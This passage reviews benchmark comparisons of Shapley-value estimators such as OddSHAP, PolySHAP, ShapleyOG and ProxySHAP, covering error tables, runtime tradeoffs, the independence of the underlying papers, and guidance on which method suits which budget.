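Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on 30 predictions in each of eight games. Two games come from deep networks, DistilBERT (a small language model that classifies film reviews) and a vision transformer. The other six come from boosted trees on tabular data with 15 to 101 features. The table gives mean squared errors for three of the games, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The units differ between games, so errors are comparable only within a column. The ranks come from a comparison of eleven estimators.

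| Estimator | Film reviews, DistilBERT (14 features) | Correlated synthetic data, trees (60) | Communities and Crime, trees (101) | Average rank, eight games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | $3.6\times10^{-4}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | 5.3 | 5.00 |
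| RegressionMSR (trees, corrected) | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ | $6.2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Without residual correction, the trees did worse than a linear surrogate on seven of the eight games. Correction cut their error by a factor of 4 to 12 in the three games shown. OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four games with 60 or more features and came second on the other four. RegressionMSR narrowly beat it on both deep networks.

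The ranking of methods can also depend on whether errors are summarized by the mean or the median. On the crime data, RegressionMSR has a lower mean error than LeverageSHAP but a higher median, 0.36 against 0.27, so a few difficult predictions determine which of the two has the lower mean. OddSHAP has the lowest mean and median errors, with a median of 0.084.

This budget suits OddSHAP. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns the values of uncorrected trees, and its accuracy is only comparable to that of RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP.

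OddSHAP took about as long to run as RegressionMSR, while LeverageSHAP and permutation sampling were generally faster. Fumagalli and colleagues also simulated evaluation times from 0.001 to 1 second. Even at 0.001 seconds, OddSHAP kept its lead when they compared methods by total time. The 11,126 evaluations for one prediction on the crime data take 11 seconds at 0.001 seconds each and about three hours at 1 second each, so with a slow model, an ordinary estimator's own computing time hardly matters.

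### Third-order terms

The PolySHAP experiments of Fumagalli and colleagues cover 15 games with 8 to 101 features, again with 30 predictions each. The tabular models are random forests of ten trees, and the value function is path-dependent. Because paired sampling already gives a linear surrogate the benefit of pairwise terms, the useful comparison is between degree 1 and degree 3. These are mean squared errors for five of the smaller games:

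| Game (features) | Model | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (8) | random forest | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-8}$ | 140 times |
| Adult (14) | random forest | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $1.9\times10^{-9}$ | 63 times |
| Real estate (15) | random forest | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-8}$ | 1,900 times |
| Images (9) | vision transformer | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | 1.2 times |
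| Film reviews (14) | DistilBERT | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | 1.3 times |

Third-order terms made a large difference for the forests and almost none for these two networks, so their benefit in low dimensions is mainly limited to tree models. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small selection of triples, and the improvements were modest for trees as well.

The advantage is also less clear for users who only need a ranking. Fumagalli and colleagues measured how many of the five most important features each method found, and how well its full ranking matched the true one. Higher-order terms often helped on both measures, but in the games with 60 or more features, several simpler methods ranked the full list better than PolySHAP. The researchers suspect the difference comes from features with small attributions, whose order matters little to most users.

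For a vision transformer on small photographs, running the model took so much of the time that the difference in total running time between PolySHAP and RegressionMSR was negligible. For random forests, which return a prediction almost instantly, fitting a polynomial of degree 3 or 4 to a game with many features took longer than fitting boosted trees.

### Adaptive selection at equal budgets

ShapleyOG, the Gaussian-process method that chooses its own coalitions, was tested on the most varied benchmark for single-feature attributions. Rundel and colleagues used 15 games with 13 to 111 features, 30 predictions per game, and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. Six of the games explain TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, so the tabular games no longer cover only tree models.

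The next table shows typical relative errors, calculated from their geometric means. An entry of 10% means that the vector of errors is a tenth as long as the vector of true Shapley values.

| Game (features), model | Evaluations | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | LeverageSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14), DistilBERT | 512 | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.7% | 21% |
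| | 8,192 | 0.46% | 0.57% | 0.46% | 0.87% | 5.6% |
| Customer churn (19), TabPFN-3 | 512 | 3.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 19% |
| | 8,192 | 0.31% | 0.39% | 0.51% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Communities and Crime (101), boosted trees | 512 | 4.6% | 14% | 29% | 10% | 18% |
| | 8,192 | 0.71% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

Over the 14 games that reach the largest budget, ShapleyOG had the lowest overall error at every budget. It matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the next best method, with as few as half the evaluations. It was the most accurate method at every budget in all five games with more than 60 features. Its largest lead, though, was on an image classifier with 14 features, where its squared error at 8,192 evaluations was less than one hundredth of OddSHAP's. In some other games with at most 20 features, another method was more accurate, particularly at large budgets.

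Part of the lead at small budgets arises because LeverageSHAP has few rows to fit. With 101 features, 256 evaluations give it 127 complementary pairs from which to estimate 100 free coefficients, which is close to the minimum. For Gaussian inputs, the squared error of such a regression is proportional to $1/(r-p-1)$ for $r$ pairs and $p$ coefficients. Going from 256 to 512 evaluations changes this from 1/26 to 1/154, so the error should fall by a factor of 5.9. On the crime data it fell by a factor of 6.1. LeverageSHAP's poor result at 256 evaluations is therefore to be expected of any regression with so few rows.

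ShapleyOG avoids this problem because it starts with the same $2d+2$ coalitions as Hu and Wang's exact formula for games of degree 2. On the crime data, these coalitions take up 204 of the first 256 evaluations. The comparison with other estimators does not show how much the starting coalitions, the Gaussian process and adaptive selection each contribute to ShapleyOG's advantage. Running the same Gaussian process on randomly drawn pairs would separate these contributions.

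### Adaptive selection at equal time

Choosing coalitions takes time, so Rundel and colleagues also compared the methods by total time, assuming that each evaluation took 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 seconds. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. From 0.1 seconds upwards, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor in the same total time.

The crime data show why the switch happens in this range. With 2,048 evaluations, ShapleyOG has a relative squared error of $2.8\times10^{-4}$ and takes about a minute for its own computations. By interpolation between the published budgets, OddSHAP needs about 5,000 evaluations for the same error. If each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds, OddSHAP needs about 500 seconds for evaluations alone, while ShapleyOG takes about 265 seconds in total. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP takes about 50 seconds plus its own running time,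 and ShapleyOG takes about 80 seconds in total.

ShapleyOG's own computations take less than a minute with up to 1,024 evaluations, even with 111 features. For the larger games, they take a few minutes with 4,096 evaluations and about 15 minutes with 8,192. The method is therefore worth using when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

In a separate test with ten predictions per game and up to 2,048 evaluations, ShapleyOG's overhead was 233 to 1,634 times smaller than its predecessor ShaplEIG's. On the crime data, the overhead fell from 18 hours to under a minute. The two methods' squared errors differed by 3% on average, although the ratio ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 in individual games. In the larger games, refitting the kernel less often saved the most time, followed by modelling only the odd part of the game.

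Quadrature made less difference in these games, but it becomes essential with more features. For a game with 1,024 features, the older algorithm did not finish computing the prior covariances of the Shapley values within 24 hours. Exact quadrature, with 514 nodes, computed all the covariances the method needs in 12 minutes per run. With eight nodes, this took 14 seconds, and the method chose the same coalitions.

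The relevant measure here is the evaluation time per coalition after batching. If a GPU evaluates 100 coalitions together in 0.1 seconds, each takes 0.001 seconds, and OddSHAP is the better choice. Background data increase the time per coalition. With 50 background points and no batching, a model that takes 2 milliseconds per prediction takes 0.1 seconds per coalition.

Adaptive selection still allows batching. ShapleyOG refits its kernel only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, so one could choose all the coalitions up to the next refit in advance and evaluate them together.

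### Interactions on 54 datasets

In the widest benchmark, Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with earlier estimators of feature interactions on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. The strongest earlier methods were ProxySPEX at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. KernelSHAP-IQ extends KernelSHAP's regression to interactions, so it has many coefficients to estimate and needs a large sample.

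ProxySHAP had lower errors than both in their respective ranges, often by orders of magnitude. Without residual correction, it also worked on games with more than 1,000 features. A linear regression with interaction terms was sometimes better than the trees, but it became impractical with many features or high-order interactions.

Tuning the boosted trees gave substantially better results than XGBoost's default settings. Because tuning is slow, Thies and colleagues collected the settings that often worked well and reused them on new games. At small and medium budgets, this worked about as well as tuning the trees for each game separately. Benchmarks that use default settings may therefore underrate tree surrogates.

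### Conflicting results for tree surrogates

In most benchmark games with many features, the model being explained is a tree ensemble, and TreeSHAP computes the exact values. A boosted-tree surrogate should have an advantage on these games because it is also built from trees. Fumagalli et al. and Thies et al. both raise this concern.

The ShapleyOG benchmark suggests that the advantage is unreliable. All five of its games with more than 60 features explain boosted trees, but RegressionMSR had 3 to 11 times the squared error of LeverageSHAP on each at 8,192 evaluations. In the OddSHAP benchmark, RegressionMSR had the lower mean error on three of the four games of this size.

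The two benchmarks use different boosting libraries, settings and target models, and any of these could explain the conflict. On the crime data at 512 evaluations, OddSHAP falls back on uncorrected trees, and its squared error was a quarter of RegressionMSR's. So either the tree settings matter a great deal, or the correction adds more noise than it removes at such a small budget. A comparison that varied one factor at a time would settle the question.

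Tree surrogates can also do well on models that are not trees. For a neural network on the 19-feature churn data, RegressionMSR's squared error at 8,192 evaluations was one-fourteenth of LeverageSHAP's. Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP kept its lead on transformers, graph neural networks and TabPFN.

### Few large neural networks

The benchmarks provide much less evidence about neural networks with many inputs. The image and text games with exact Shapley values have at most 16 features, and with 14 features, 8,192 evaluations cover half of all coalitions. The churn game is more informative, because 8,192 evaluations cover only 1.6% of its coalitions. But it still has far fewer features than the hundreds of words to which people usually want to attribute a language model's output.

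Thies and colleagues had no exact values for the larger games that explain the image-text model CLIP, so they added and removed inputs in the order given by each explanation and measured how quickly the model's output changed. Relative to its running time, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than the two alternatives they tested. These results show that the explanations identify influential inputs, but they do not measure the error in any attribution.

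A long sampling run could fill this gap. On the crime data, permutation sampling has a relative error of 4.6% after 8,192 evaluations. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, as it usually does, reaching 0.5% would take about 700,000. For a small neural network that behaved similarly and took a millisecond per coalition, computing a reference that accurate would take about 12 minutes per prediction. An error of 0.5% is small enough to distinguish an estimator with an error of 2% from one with 5%.

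The four papers are also not independent. Fabian Fumagalli and R. Teal Witter co-authored all of them, and Witter also helped develop LeverageSHAP and RegressionMSR. All four use the shapiq software package, and some of the image and text games recur. Each paper's own method comes out at or near the top. OddSHAP's second place in the ShapleyOG paper is more convincing than its first place in its own, because the ShapleyOG paper was proposing a competing method. A replication by an unconnected group, with new games, would be more useful than another benchmark of this kind.

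### Which method to use

If the model has an exact algorithm for the value function of interest, that algorithm is the first choice. Sampling makes sense for a tree ensemble only if the explained output is something like a probability or a class vote. The ranking of the other methods depends mainly on the number of evaluations per feature.

| Situation | First choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble, raw score | TreeSHAP or its quadrature version | exact for the chosen game |
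| Product-kernel model, or a regression whose output is a product of factors | quadrature | exact up to a chosen tolerance |
| Black box, up to about 13 features | evaluate every coalition | exact |
| Black box, fewer than 2 evaluations per feature | boosted trees | thin |
| Black box, 2 to 10 evaluations per feature | LeverageSHAP with pairing | good for tree models, limited for networks |
| Black box, more than 10 evaluations per feature | OddSHAP | good for tree models, small games only for networks |
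| Black box, at least 0.1 seconds per evaluation, up to a few thousand evaluations | ShapleyOG | one paper |
| Interactions between features | ProxySHAP, corrected only in small games | one paper, many datasets |

A game with 13 features has 8,192 coalitions, which equals the largest budget in the ShapleyOG benchmark. That budget is therefore enough to evaluate every coalition and compute the Shapley values exactly.

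With fewer than two evaluations per feature, a paired linear regression has too little data to determine its coefficients, and ShapleyOG cannot complete its initial set of coalitions. Boosted trees still return an answer. In earlier work that Fumagalli and colleagues cite, ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP below five evaluations per feature and about equally accurate above that. But errors are large at such low budgets, and probably only the few largest attributions can be trusted.

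With two to ten evaluations per feature, LeverageSHAP and uncorrected trees perform about equally well. LeverageSHAP is simpler and has a full-budget guarantee. Stratified estimators such as SVARM are a poor choice in this range. On the crime data with 512 evaluations, SVARM's relative squared error was 4.2, which is worse than giving every feature an attribution of zero.

For deep networks with more than ten evaluations per feature, RegressionMSR is a reasonable alternative to OddSHAP and was slightly more accurate in the OddSHAP benchmark. For a tree-like model with about 15 features or fewer, a full cubic polynomial can be better than either. If evaluations are fast, running more of them can also make up for a less accurate method. On the crime data, LeverageSHAP needs roughly two and a half times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP's error at 8,192 evaluations, which adds about 12 seconds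 at a millisecond each.

At 8,192 evaluations on the crime data, switching from LeverageSHAP to ShapleyOG reduces the relative error from 1.9% to 0.7%. A difference of this size often matters less than the choice of value function. In the small two-feature tree, for example, switching from the interventional to the path-dependent game changed one attribution from 4.2 to 5.4.

There is the least evidence for the slowest games, in which each evaluation requires retraining a model. Adaptive selection should help most there, because each evaluation it avoids takes a long time. The closest case in the ShapleyOG benchmark is a forest-fire game with 13 features, in which TabPFN-3 receives a new training table for every coalition, with the absent features removed. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than ShapleyOG on that game at every budget from 256 to 4,096 evaluations.
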